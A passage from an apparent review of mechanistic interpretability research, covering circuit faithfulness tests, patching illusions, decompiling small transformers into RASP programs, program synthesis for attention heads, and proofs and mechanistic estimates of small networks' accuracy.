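Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, measured how much the choice matters. They compared pairs of equal-sized circuits, one of which reproduced the full model's answers on new prompts better than the other. They scored each circuit's faithfulness by replacing the signals outside it, then counted how often the worse circuit scored higher.

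In one task, a language model has to end a span of years with a year later than the first. The worse circuit scored higher than the better one in 4.4 per cent of pairs when the replacement values came from other prompts, 6.2 per cent when they were averages and 53.4 per cent when they were zeros. But zeros are sometimes more reliable than averages. When Geng and colleagues compared a published circuit for a name-completion task with altered versions of it, they got the wrong order in 33.9 per cent of pairs with averages and 3.9 per cent with zeros.

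The comparison favours replacements from other prompts, because Geng and colleagues used the same kind of replacement to decide which circuit was better. Even so, that method sometimes ranked the worse circuit higher, at rates from 0.7 to 16.3 per cent, in all ten small networks they tested whose mechanisms were known in advance. They suspected that a circuit behaves differently when the network around it changes. When they restored some of the original signals in 100 selected cases, the circuits were ranked correctly in 96.

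### Heads that cover for each other

An ablation with no effect doesn't prove that the removed part was unused. Suppose two heads both copy the right answer and either is enough. A researcher who removed them one at a time would see no change and dismiss both, even though the model can't produce the answer when both are removed together.

By the usual criteria, a reading is faithful if removing the important parts hurts the model's performance and removing the rest does not. Kadem and Zheng point out that these criteria assume each removal has the same effect whatever else is present. This assumption often fails in transformers, because heads interact through the residual stream and later components can compensate for a missing one. So when an early study removed BERT's 144 heads one at a time and found that most contributed little, that didn't show that the network could work without most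 of them at once.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, cites redundant pathways as one reason strict tests are hard to pass. It says that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of behavioural variance and is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at once.

### Patches that open a dormant path

A patch can also succeed for the wrong reason. The danger arises when researchers patch a single direction in an activation vector and leave the rest alone, as they often do when looking for the place where a network stores some variable. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate it with a tiny network that outputs its own input x:

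hidden units = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

Only the third unit contributes to the output. The first contains x but has no effect on the output, while the second could affect it but is always 0.

A researcher runs the network on 1 and patches from a run on 5, along the direction halfway between the first two units. The hidden vectors are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Along that direction they differ by (2, 2, 0), so the patched vector is (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching the third unit would give the same output. From the output alone, the researcher might conclude that the network carries x through the first two units, even though they contribute nothing in a normal run.

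Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model from OpenAI. After text such as "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a book to", the model favours "Mary". They patched in activations from a version with the first two names swapped and measured how far the logit gap between "Mary" and "John" closed. Patching one whole MLP widened the gap by 8 per cent, so that MLP didn't seem to help carry the information about order. Yet patching a single direction inside it, found by optimisation, closed the gap by 46.7 per cent.

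At least three quarters of the dimensions in that MLP's hidden vector have no effect on its output. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions, the effect dropped to 13.5 per cent, even though the removed part has no effect by itself. A direction in the residual stream did much better on the same check, with its effect falling from 140.7 to 127.5 per cent.

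Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the check also rejects correct answers. In the three-unit network, they applied it to the third unit itself. Removing the part of that direction that the output weights ignore leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from 5 into 1 along this vector gives 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20 per cent of the original effect remains.

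That figure depends on leaving the vector at its shortened length. Makelov and colleagues' formula uses vectors of length 1, and rescaling the vector to that length makes the patch give the full 5, contrary to the prediction in a footnote of the reply. But the misleading direction also gives 5 after rescaling. The objection to the toy example therefore still holds in a different form, because the check doesn't distinguish the two directions in this network.

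Wu and colleagues also argue that there may be no fact about which direction is the real one. A network that computes x − x + x copies its input, and either the first two terms or the last two can be treated as cancelling. Makelov and colleagues accept this for the toy network, where rotating the hidden units makes the misleading direction serve as the third unit. They reply that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix an MLP's activations with the residual stream.

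The two groups also judge success differently. Wu and colleagues use interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the proposed procedure predicts. They had seen about 85 per cent in another study, but the direction in the MLP scored at most 4.2 per cent, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure how much of the logit gap a swap closes, because several components may each supply part of a signal. In their view, a component that closes nearly half the gap matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone.

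Whichever measure is used, the patch's success shows only that the direction can control the output. Showing that the network normally uses the direction requires more evidence, and in GPT-2, patching the whole MLP suggested that it does not.

### Simplified networks on new inputs

Each of these tests uses a particular set of inputs, and a reading may hold only for those inputs. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* by building simplified networks of the kind that readings often describe.

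Researchers trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer on strings with 20 types of bracket and a maximum depth of 10. The second-layer head looks up the last unmatched opening bracket. They then compressed this head's queries and keys to their four most important dimensions. On strings whose arrangement of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training, the compressed network matched nearly 100 per cent of the original's predictions. On new arrangements, the original was still almost perfect, but the compressed network often made different predictions. Even with eight dimensions, it failed on some strings of depth 11 and 12 that the original handled correctly.

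The main dimensions seem to record coarse features, such as whether the depth is odd or even, which are often enough to find the right bracket in familiar strings. The finer distinctions that the network needs for other strings account for little of the variation between its vectors, so the compression discards them.

Another simplification erred in the opposite direction, by making the network look more accurate than it was. Friedman and colleagues gave all of the second head's attention to the bracket with the highest score. The simplified version matched the original except on deeper nesting, where the original was right about 75 per cent of the time and the simplified version did slightly better.

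They repeated the compression on four-layer models that predict the next character of computer code. The models were trained only on Java, and the simplified versions matched them less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go. Simplifying a head that behaves like an induction head caused the largest gap. With its queries and keys cut to 16 dimensions, the model's predictions for repeated words agreed with the original's 75 per cent of the time in Java and as little as 61 per cent in the other languages. Deeper nesting in Java produced no such gap, perhaps because the surrounding code gives other clues to the right bracket.

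### Many explanations that pass

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked how many explanations can pass the same test. They trained networks small enough that they could check every possibility. One task was XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A procedure can compute this as "at least one, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

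One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and no attention. Méloux and colleagues searched it in two ways:

- **Circuit first.** They listed all of its subnetworks and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly without the rest. Then they looked for ways to label each neuron as a logic gate that fitted its activations. Each circuit had 535.8 such labellings on average.
- **Procedure first.** They took two candidate procedures and looked for neurons that could stand for the intermediate steps. They required an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent. Both procedures passed, with 159 different placements between them.

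As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one circuit explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, presumably because the network had less spare capacity.

The circuit-first numbers partly reflect a lenient test. A subnetwork passes if it gives the right answers on its own, even if the full network doesn't depend on it, and the gate labels only have to fit the activations. The 159 placements are harder to dismiss because they passed an interventional test perfectly. However, these networks have no attention heads, and with only four possible inputs, there are few chances to show that an explanation is false.

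Researchers' choice of settings can also change the explanation they reach. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) ran automatic circuit searches on GPT-2 small's name-completion task with 15,840 combinations of published settings. About half of them produced a circuit, and two of these circuits typically shared only 4 per cent of their connections. Mahale turned each circuit into a short standard statement about how the model works, and the statements differed for 73.2 per cent of pairs. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the next most common attributed it to late layers.

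Some of that disagreement comes from comparing large circuits with small ones. When the circuits were the same size and the statement left size out, 27 per cent of pairs still disagreed about which layers were responsible. Random circuits disagreed in 38 per cent of pairs, so circuits found by search agree more often than chance, but the searches don't settle even this rough question for one model and one task.

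One reply is that an explanation can be useful without being unique, as long as it predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. Méloux and colleagues discuss this view sympathetically and draw a comparison to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different entities but make the same predictions.

The reply works well for XOR because every valid explanation gives the same answer on all four inputs, so the choice between them matters only to someone who wants to alter the network's internals. Bracket networks have many more possible inputs. Two explanations that agree on every string up to depth 10 may disagree at depth 12, in which case at most one of them is useful at that depth.

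## Can the program be recovered automatically?

In most cases so far, a person guessed the procedure and then tested the guess on the network. Software can already search for circuits, but someone still has to work out what each part of a circuit computes. A circuit is a set of parts and connections, and it usually covers prompts of only one length and layout. A program would be more useful because it spells out every step and runs on inputs of any length. To extract one, researchers first need a language whose programs a transformer could plausibly be running.

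### A programming language for transformers

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, designed such a language, called RASP. Its variables are sequences with one value per position. Elementwise operations change each value separately, as an MLP does. The select operation compares every pair of positions and marks the pairs that meet a condition, which gives an all-or-nothing attention pattern. The aggregate operation then averages the values at the selected positions. This program uses one operation of each kind to compute what fraction of the tokens so far are x:

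```
is_x  = indicator(tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac  = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

For the input x a c x, the first line gives 1, 0, 0, 1. The second line makes each position select itself and everything before it, and the third averages the first line's values over the selected positions, giving 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. A transformer could do this with one MLP followed by one attention head.

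Such a program proves that a transformer can solve the task, but a trained transformer may solve it differently. Weiss and colleagues wrote programs for eight tasks, worked out how many layers and heads each program needs, and trained transformers of that size. The best networks reached at least about 96 per cent accuracy on every task. Their attention patterns fully matched the program's on only one task, counting how often each token occurs in a string with a start marker. On string reversal, the second-layer head matched the program but the first-layer head did not.

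Networks with one layer sorted almost as well as those with the two layers the program needs. The one-layer networks attended fairly uniformly, and seem to have counted each token and worked out the order from the counts. On three of the harder tasks, Weiss and colleagues also trained networks to imitate the program's attention patterns, and these networks were more than 99 per cent accurate. So the networks could run the programs, but ordinary training usually led to a different method.

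### Networks with a known program

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduces a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. It converts elementwise operations into MLPs and each pair of select and aggregate operations into an attention head. Every variable gets its own dimensions in the residual stream. The compiled version of the program above has 14 dimensions, 12 for the input and one each for is_x and frac.

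Because researchers know exactly what a compiled network does, they can check whether an interpretability method describes it correctly. Lindner and colleagues recommend treating this check as a minimum requirement, since compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones and have no layer normalisation.

They also tried to make the networks more realistic by training a compression of the residual stream into fewer dimensions. A compressed sorting network stayed almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's. The original network used a separate dimension for each possible place in the sorted list, while the compressed one seemed to store a number's place as a single quantity. A small amount of training had changed the implementation, so the original program no longer described exactly how the network worked.

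In 2023, Friedman, Wettig and Chen introduced a compromise called Transformer Programs. *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (2024) describes these as transformers with a restricted design, which researchers train by gradient descent and then automatically convert into readable code. According to *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024), these restricted models struggle with long inputs and with learning concise programs. Researchers also can't tell from the code what an ordinary transformer would have learned.

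### From a trained network back to a program

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary transformers, which were small GPT-2-style networks with one, two or four layers, on strings of up to 50 tokens. Their version of RASP uses softmax weights instead of all-or-nothing selection, so it can represent a trained attention head exactly.

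The first obstacle is the divisor in layer normalisation, which varies with the input and so prevents a neat split into separate terms. Huang and colleagues replace it with a constant, learned separately for each place where the network normalises. The method works only if this replacement barely changes the network's predictions, so they check this for every network.

The rest of the rewriting is algebra. The residual stream starts with a token and a position, which become the program's first two variables. An attention score in the first layer splits into four terms, each pairing the query's token or position with the key's token or position. Each term becomes one select line in the program. The head's output splits into two new variables, one for the tokens it attended to and one for their positions. For example, if a head puts weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on the tokens a, b and a, the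 first variable records 0.7 for a and 0.3 for b. A person can read this directly, unlike the vector that the head writes. The MLPs remain unexplained functions at this stage.

Rewriting later layers in the same way produces enormous programs. In a network with four layers of four heads, each head creates a new version of every existing variable, and the method also tries to split each MLP into single-variable functions. The number of variables therefore grows tenfold with every layer, from 2 to 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000. Each head in the last layer needs a select line for every pair of the 2,000 variables that reach it, or four million lines per head. The whole program would have 16,201,616 lines, a figure Huang and colleagues calculated from a formula without writing the program out.

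They prune in stages instead, so most of these lines never have to be created. The first stage removes connections between whole components, the second removes individual paths through the network, and the third removes individual terms from the attention scores. Every connection has an adjustable gate. Closing the gate replaces the signal with a constant that is the same for all inputs and positions. An optimiser adjusts the gates and constants together to minimise both the number of open gates and the change in the network's output.

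Finally, the method tries to replace each remaining matrix or function with a named primitive. For attention scores, "k == q" means attending to a match, and "k == q − 1" applied to positions means attending to the previous position. One primitive for MLPs keeps only the largest entry of a vector. If no primitive works well enough, the method simplifies the matrix by pushing its entries towards zero and then towards whole numbers. A person then has to interpret the result.

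In the published programs, primitives replaced 34 per cent of the select operations, 30 per cent of the operations that turn variables into logits, and 19 per cent of the MLP operations. The pipeline finds the structure of a program automatically but leaves most of the individual operations for a person to interpret.

### Which networks could be decompiled

Huang and colleagues considered a network decompiled if some program agreed with it on at least 90 per cent of random test inputs. To agree on an input, the program had to make the same prediction as the network at every position that counted in training. The test inputs had up to 150 tokens, three times the training length.

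They expected success only with networks that show length generalization. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) had proposed a link between length generalization on a task and how simple a program for the task can be, in a restricted version of RASP. For each task, Huang and colleagues trained networks with many combinations of settings and kept the one that did best on long inputs:

| | Tasks where the best network length-generalized | Decompiled | Tasks where no network did | Decompiled |
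|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The algorithmic tasks include sorting, copying and counting. The formal languages are sets of strings defined by simple rules, such as Dyck languages with one type of bracket.

The largest reduction, from 16,201,616 lines to three, was in the program of a network that finds the most frequent letter in a string. The three lines average over all the tokens with equal weights, use each letter's share as its logit, and apply softmax. The 56-line program of another network for this task, with one layer of four heads, was reduced to the same three lines. Like the sorter that spreads its attention evenly, these networks do the task with an attention pattern that looks featureless on a heat map.

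The results were also fairly consistent between runs. Huang and colleagues trained ten copies of the one-layer network from different random starting points. Pruning gave seven different circuits, but all ten copies had the same program, because a program doesn't specify which head performs an operation. They also repeated the pruning with different settings on each of 21 networks, and for 10 of them every run gave exactly the same program. This is encouraging because the automatic circuit searches on GPT-2 often gave incompatible explanations when the settings changed, although the networks and tasks here are much simpler.

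The link between decompilation and length generalization was weaker among the retrained copies. On a task where the model must find the majority bit in each of three interleaved strings, two of ten copies could be decompiled, although none of the ten handled long inputs well. On a copying task where no pair of neighbouring tokens occurs twice, all ten copies handled long inputs, but three could not be decompiled.

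Some of the published programs also became less faithful when primitives replaced their matrices. Agreement fell from 92 to 80 per cent for one program and from 94 to 86 per cent for another, though for both tasks a program from a second network stayed above 90 per cent. Because Huang and colleagues pruned the networks on inputs of the same lengths as those in the test, the scores don't show whether agreement would hold at 300 tokens.

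Agreement shows only that the remaining parts are sufficient once the optimiser has replaced everything else with helpful constants. The intact network may still use some of the discarded parts.

### Two recovered programs

One network learned to copy a list of numbers in which no number repeats. Leaving out some special rules for markers, its program is:

```
s1 = select(q = pos, k = pos, k == q - 1)
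a1 = aggregate(s1, token)
s2 = select(q = token, k = a1, k == q)
a2 = aggregate(s2, token)
logits = project(a2)
prediction = softmax(logits + bias)
```

Suppose the input is 14, 23, 6 and a separator, and the network has already written 14. The program's first four lines are the induction mechanism, which stores each position's predecessor in a1 and retrieves 23. The pipeline found this mechanism without anyone picking out heads by eye. A special rule for the separator starts the copy with the right number, and the bias produces the end marker when no other token has a high logit. The program agreed with the network on 94 per cent of inputs.

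A network trained to copy the list backwards learned a closely related program. This program finds an earlier occurrence of the current number and copies the predecessor stored there instead of the number itself.

Copying is harder when numbers can repeat and only pairs of neighbours are unique, because the network has to match two tokens at once. Huang and colleagues decompiled two saved versions of one such network. In the earlier version, one select operation matches the current token, another matches the token before it, and the head adds their scores, so the position where both match scores highest. In the final version, an MLP first combines three neighbouring tokens into a single variable, and the head compares these combinations. Both versions solved the task, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the change in procedure.

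The second program handles strings of one type of bracket nested up to four deep. At every position, the network has to indicate which symbols may come next: an opening bracket, a closing bracket or the end of the string. Its program is even shorter:

```
a1 = aggregate(uniform, token)
new_a1 = elementwise_op(a1)
logits = project(new_a1)
prediction = sigmoid(logits)
```

The first line records what share of the tokens so far are opening brackets, closing brackets and start markers. (The sigmoid in the last line gives a separate yes or no for each symbol.) The second line does most of the work by applying these rules:

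- An opening bracket may follow if the share of opening brackets minus the share of closing brackets is less than four times the share of start markers.
- A closing bracket may follow if there are more opening than closing brackets.
- The string may end if the two are equal.

Suppose a string's shares are 0.2 for the start marker, 0.6 for opening brackets and 0.2 for closing brackets. The difference between the two bracket shares is 0.4, which is less than 4 × 0.2, so another opening bracket is allowed. There is always exactly one start marker, so the network can work out the string's length from that marker's share. Dividing 0.4 by 0.2 gives the current depth, 2.

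Uniform attention is sufficient here, as the theory of bracket matching suggests, and with only one type of bracket the network never needs to know which bracket is still open. No primitive matched the function in the second line, so Huang and colleagues inferred its rules by examining what it does with sample inputs. People therefore still had to interpret the most important step in this program.

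The program for a maximum depth of two was longer, at nine lines, even though the task is easier. That network attends unequally to opening and closing brackets and then has to compensate. The length of a recovered program depends on the network as well as the task.

### What a failure means

When the method fails on networks that don't length-generalize, Huang and colleagues interpret the failure as a finding about those networks, which may rely on tangled heuristics that no short program describes. They acknowledge that a failure could also come from a flaw in the method.

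The most useful evidence on this comes from the five formal languages whose networks were 100 per cent accurate on long strings but couldn't be decompiled. All five networks failed when a constant replaced the layer-normalisation divisor. One of the languages is brackets nested up to three deep. A short program for it exists, because changing the 4 in the program above to a 3 produces one, and networks for depths of 2, 4 and 12 were all decompiled. The depth-3 network may have learned a different procedure, or much the same one but with the division in layer normalisation as part of the calculation.

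Another of the five languages consists of strings without three zeros in a row. A program could check the current and previous tokens and forbid another zero if both are zeros, so the task is not too complicated. In a third language, the last symbol other than 2 must be 0. Earlier theory suggests that a closely related version of RASP has no program for this language, so one would expect failure there.

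Huang and colleagues pruned the failed networks again with layer normalisation intact, to find out whether it was the only problem. Most still needed a large share of their connections to reach 90 per cent agreement. This supports the idea that these networks' computation is more tangled, although a dense circuit could also be a simple procedure spread over many parts.

They also took six networks that were nearly perfect at the training lengths but poor on the longest strings, and required the program to match them only on strings of up to 50 tokens. Three of the six could then be decompiled. In the main test, a program for one of these three would also have had to reproduce the network's mistakes on long strings. The other three could not be decompiled even at lengths where they were almost always right. They are the best evidence that a network can solve a task without running a short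 program, but this assumes that the constant divisor and the pruning would have revealed such a program if one existed.

A successful decompilation therefore tells us much more than a failed one.

### Python programs that imitate attention

Huang and colleagues' method applies to small networks trained on one task. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (June 2026), Hayes, Li and Andreas work with full language models but have a narrower goal. They use one language model to write Python programs that imitate the attention patterns of another.

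For each head, a summary of its recorded attention patterns on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, went into a prompt. A language model, mainly Claude Sonnet 4, then wrote a function that takes a sentence and returns an attention table. The model was shown where the function had done well and badly, and could revise it once. This produced 1,664 programs, one for every head in BERT, GPT-2 small, TinyLlama and Llama-3B, for about $150 in total.

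Hayes and colleagues score a program by its overlap with the real pattern. They add up the smaller of the two weights in each cell, then divide by the sum of the larger weights. If a head's weights are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 and the program predicts 1, 0 and 0, the overlap is 0.8/1.2, or 67 per cent.

They then gave each head the program in the library that fitted it best. The average overlap was 69 per cent for GPT-2, 74 per cent for TinyLlama and 79 per cent for Llama-3B. A table in the appendix lists lower figures for GPT-2 and TinyLlama, 61 and 67 per cent, with no explanation of the difference. BERT's patterns were harder to imitate.

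For 95.8 per cent of heads in GPT-2 and 99.9 per cent in TinyLlama, the best program was one written for a different head. The program written for the head itself had an average overlap of 46 per cent in GPT-2 and 28 per cent in TinyLlama. Much of the success therefore comes from choosing among many generic patterns, and one of the most common is to attend mainly to the first token. If a head is an attention sink that puts 90 per cent of its weight on that token, a program that puts all its weight there has an overlap of at least 82 per cent, even though it does not capture what the head does with the other 10 per cent.

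A high overlap doesn't guarantee that a program preserves what affects the model's predictions, so Hayes and colleagues also inserted the programs' attention tables into the models, starting with the heads that fitted best. In the best case, replacing 25 per cent of heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 16 per cent, though the test used the same collection of stories as the programs.

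To judge the increase, one has to know how much the heads matter in the first place. Inserting programs from the wrong category was disastrous, raising perplexity by more than 1,000 per cent before a tenth of the heads had been replaced. But a wrong pattern can do more harm than no pattern, because it makes a nearly idle head write misleading information. Deleting the same heads is a more demanding comparison:

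| Model | Programs compared with deletion, by perplexity |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Programs better at every level tested |
| Llama-3B | Programs better at every level tested |
| TinyLlama | No difference until about a quarter of heads are replaced, then programs better |

Hayes and colleagues suggest that the first heads replaced in TinyLlama are mostly attention sinks, which the model can do without.

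On six question-answering tests, the models lost little accuracy when programs replaced 30 to 40 per cent of their heads. Hayes and colleagues conclude that the programs almost completely capture what those heads do. This is hard to accept for GPT-2 and TinyLlama, because deleting heads had nearly the same effect on the tests as replacing them, until about half the heads were gone in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama. Within those ranges, the tests can't confirm that a program has captured a head's role, because they barely detect that the head is missing.

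### Where a head attends, why, and what it moves

Even a perfect imitation of an attention pattern wouldn't explain how the head produces it. On A B C A, the same Python program would fit both an ordinary induction head and one that works from a copied position. The decompiled copying program distinguishes them because its second select line compares the current token with a1, the stored predecessor. For a head that works from a copied position, that line would compare positions instead.

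The Python programs can also use grammatical labels that the head may not have. Hayes and colleagues gave the program-writing model access to spaCy, a library that labels the grammar of a sentence. A program that uses spaCy to find a verb's subject could closely match a head that relies on a cruder cue, such as attending to the most recent noun. The two would differ only on sentences where the cue is wrong, and these may be rare in children's stories.

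The programs also don't describe what a head moves. The replacement experiments change only the attention table and keep the head's own value and output weights, so if the model still works well, that is partly due to an OV circuit nobody has explained. In the sorter whose heads attend alike, a single Python program could describe the attention of both the copying head and the suppressing head.

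## How completely has any small model been explained?

Huang and colleagues counted a network as decompiled if a program agreed with it on at least 90 per cent of inputs, which can leave a good deal unexplained. A stricter test is whether someone who understands the mechanism can work out the network's accuracy from its weights, without testing it on many examples. Researchers have tried both proving a lower limit on the accuracy and estimating it. The group that developed the estimation standard claims a more or less full understanding of only very small networks, the largest with 32 parameters.

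### Proving that a network finds the maximum

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 transformers to find the largest number in a sequence of four, each between 0 and 63. Each transformer had one layer with one head, no MLP and 8,320 parameters. On average, the models were right on 99.92 per cent of all possible sequences.

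The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Increasing a number by 1 raises its attention score by about 1.24, whatever number is in the last position, where the network gives its answer. So 31 gets about 3.4 times as much attention as 30. If the head attended to only one number, that number's logit would be about 22 above the average of the others.

Suppose the input is 5, 20, 30, 31, and assume the lead of 22 is the same over every other number. The head puts about 78 per cent of its attention on 31 and nearly all the rest on 30, so the logit for 31 is about 12 higher than the logit for 30. If the input is 30, 30, 30, 31, the attention on 31 falls to 53 per cent and the gap shrinks to only 1.5. The network is right both times, but in the second case a fairly small error elsewhere could change the answer.

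Each proof combines a general argument with a calculation. The argument shows that, for any network of this design, the calculation never overestimates the network's accuracy. Gross and colleagues then run the calculation on a particular network's weights. Nearly all of the proof's length is in the calculation, so they measure length by counting arithmetic operations.

The brute-force proof runs the network on all 16.8 million sequences. It gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the mechanism, but it takes about 140 trillion operations.

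A much shorter proof uses the way softmax combines the numbers. Whether the right answer beats a particular wrong one depends on the sign of a sum with one term for each number in the input. Take the input 3, 5, 9, 2. The terms for 3 and 5 must add up to at least twice the smaller of the two. So if the network is right on both 3, 3, 9, 2 and 5, 5, 9, 2, it must also be right on 3, 5, 9, 2. The proof therefore only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers. (Position has a small effect too, and the proof assumes the least favourable order.)

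Even shorter proofs use more of the mechanism, such as the fact that small numbers get little attention when a much larger one is present. Unlike an ordinary ablation, these proofs must assume that whatever the description leaves out takes the value that most hurts the model's performance.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every sequence | 99.9% | 140 trillion | 1 billion |
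| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million | 16,000 |
| Group the small numbers and bound parts separately | 70.2% | 2 million | 8,000 |
| The same, without allowing for parts that vary together | 34.9% | 2 million | 8,000 |

The last column estimates how many free numbers one would still need to describe the network's behaviour, given what the proof assumes about its structure. This estimate falls as the proofs get shorter, which supports the idea that finding a short proof requires understanding the mechanism.

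The bottom two rows differ by one technique. Suppose one part of the network adds 10 to the right answer's lead on some inputs while another part subtracts 10, and on other inputs they swap roles. The two parts always cancel, but a proof that adds up each part's worst value gets −20. Moving the predictable share of one part into the other before looking for the worst case avoids this and doubles the guarantee.

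The network gets nearly all sequences right, but the proof guarantees only 70 per cent because it can't rule out that the leftover errors combine in the worst possible way. The reading may still hold on the other 30 per cent. Allowing for the worst case can weaken a guarantee much further. The attention scores follow the size of the attended number almost perfectly, so a simple approximation of the whole table of scores has a small error. But when Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix behind the table separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst way, their limit on the total error was orders of magnitude too large, which made the guarantee worthless.

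The bounds do reflect how accurate a reading is. Among the 151 networks, proofs of the same kind gave tighter bounds for those that the simplified description of attention fits better. The proofs also revealed a gap in the explanation. Gross and colleagues couldn't shorten the part about copying without multiplying out the OV matrices, apparently because they didn't know how a 32-dimensional head copies 64 different numbers.

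*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) measures an explanation's accuracy by the tightness of the bound and its simplicity by the length of the proof, and notes a trade-off between the two. Other researchers have since applied the approach to modular addition and to the group operations discussed earlier, and again more detailed explanations gave better bounds. But people still write these proofs by hand, which *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies as the main obstacle to using them on larger networks.

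### Estimating the accuracy instead

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on these proofs, considers proof too strict a standard for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) argues that a proof must allow for every way a network's parts could interact, including accidental ones, and that a lack of structure is very hard to prove. To estimate how often 0 occurs among the digits of π, one can treat the digits as random and guess a tenth. ARC wants to reason about networks in the same way, by assuming that parts are unrelated until someone points out a connection. For the network that finds the maximum, an estimate of this kind came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees did.

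ARC now calls this a mechanistic estimate, one deduced from the network's structure instead of extrapolated from examples. The term has no formal definition, but ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the difference. Suppose a network has 1,024 possible inputs, and everything known about its structure suggests an average output of 0. A researcher tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. The mechanistic estimate is 100/1,024, or about 0.1, because nothing in the known structure connects those 100 inputs to the rest. If the network does always output 1, ARC expects there to be a reason, and the estimate can rise to 1 once someone finds it.

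ARC judges these estimates in two ways. One is to check whether a mechanistic estimate matches sampling, meaning that its mean squared error is no larger for the same amount of computation. For comparison, if a network is right 95 per cent of the time, testing it on 10,000 random inputs typically gives its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. A single estimate could be right by luck, so ARC averages the error over several trained networks, or over copies of one network with noise added to the weights.

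The other is **surprise accounting**, which measures in bits how much coincidence an explanation leaves. It adds the surprise of the explanation (the facts one had to check in the network) to the surprise that remains once one has the explanation. ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that outputs TRUE for all 256 settings of its eight inputs:

| Explanation | Bits to state it | Bits left over | Total |
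|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR, which is TRUE three quarters of the time | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The last gate is an OR, and one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The final explanation takes 23 bits because it involves checking 23 facts about the gates. It leaves no uncertainty, because "X or not X" is always true.

For a trained network, ARC defines full understanding as a total surprise no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the weights. Under this definition, even a lookup table can fully explain a network that has only memorised its answers. But nobody can measure the optimisation precisely, so ARC has to judge whether it plausibly matches the total surprise.

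### Networks with 10, 32 and 432 parameters

In January 2026, ARC's *AlgZoo* presented a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The collection includes transformers, but the three networks that the paper works through are recurrent and have no attention patterns. They read a list one number at a time, update a hidden vector at each step, and must then give the position of the second-largest number.

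The smallest of the three has ten parameters and reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so it has to pick the position of the smaller one. ARC built an idealised version by hand, whose hidden vector ends up as

(ReLU(x₁ − x₀), ReLU(x₀ − x₁))

The first position's logit is the vector's first entry minus its second, and the second position's logit is the negative of that. For the list 3, 5, the vector is (2, 0) and the logits are 2 and −2, so the network correctly picks the first position.

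The trained version is less tidy. The gap between its logits is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive and take different values in six regions of the input plane. In four regions, knowing which coefficient is larger proves that the answer is always right. In the other two, perfect accuracy would require equal coefficients, and they agree to about one part in 2,048. The network therefore fails only when the two inputs are almost equal. With a handful of operations, ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs.

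The explanation uses 40 bits: 14 for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for the comparisons in the first four regions and 22 for the two near-equalities. ARC considers it plausible that training also used about 40 bits of optimisation, since training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal. ARC therefore counts the network as fully understood. However, the method amounts to checking the regions one by one, and their number grows exponentially with the number of steps.

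The 32-parameter network reads three numbers and is 98.5 per cent accurate. ARC used approximate symmetries in the network's weights to reduce the number of cases, and the resulting estimate roughly matched the one from sampling. ARC is less sure that this amounts to full understanding, but the analysis was good enough to hand-build a version that is 99.99 per cent accurate.

The network with 432 parameters reads ten numbers, has 16 hidden neurons and is 95.3 per cent accurate. ARC found that five of the neurons track maximums, some of which leave out one of the recent numbers. The maximums that leave out a number help the network find the second-largest number. In the list 4, 9, 7, leaving out the 4 or the 7 gives a maximum of 9, but leaving out the 9 gives 7, which is the second-largest number.

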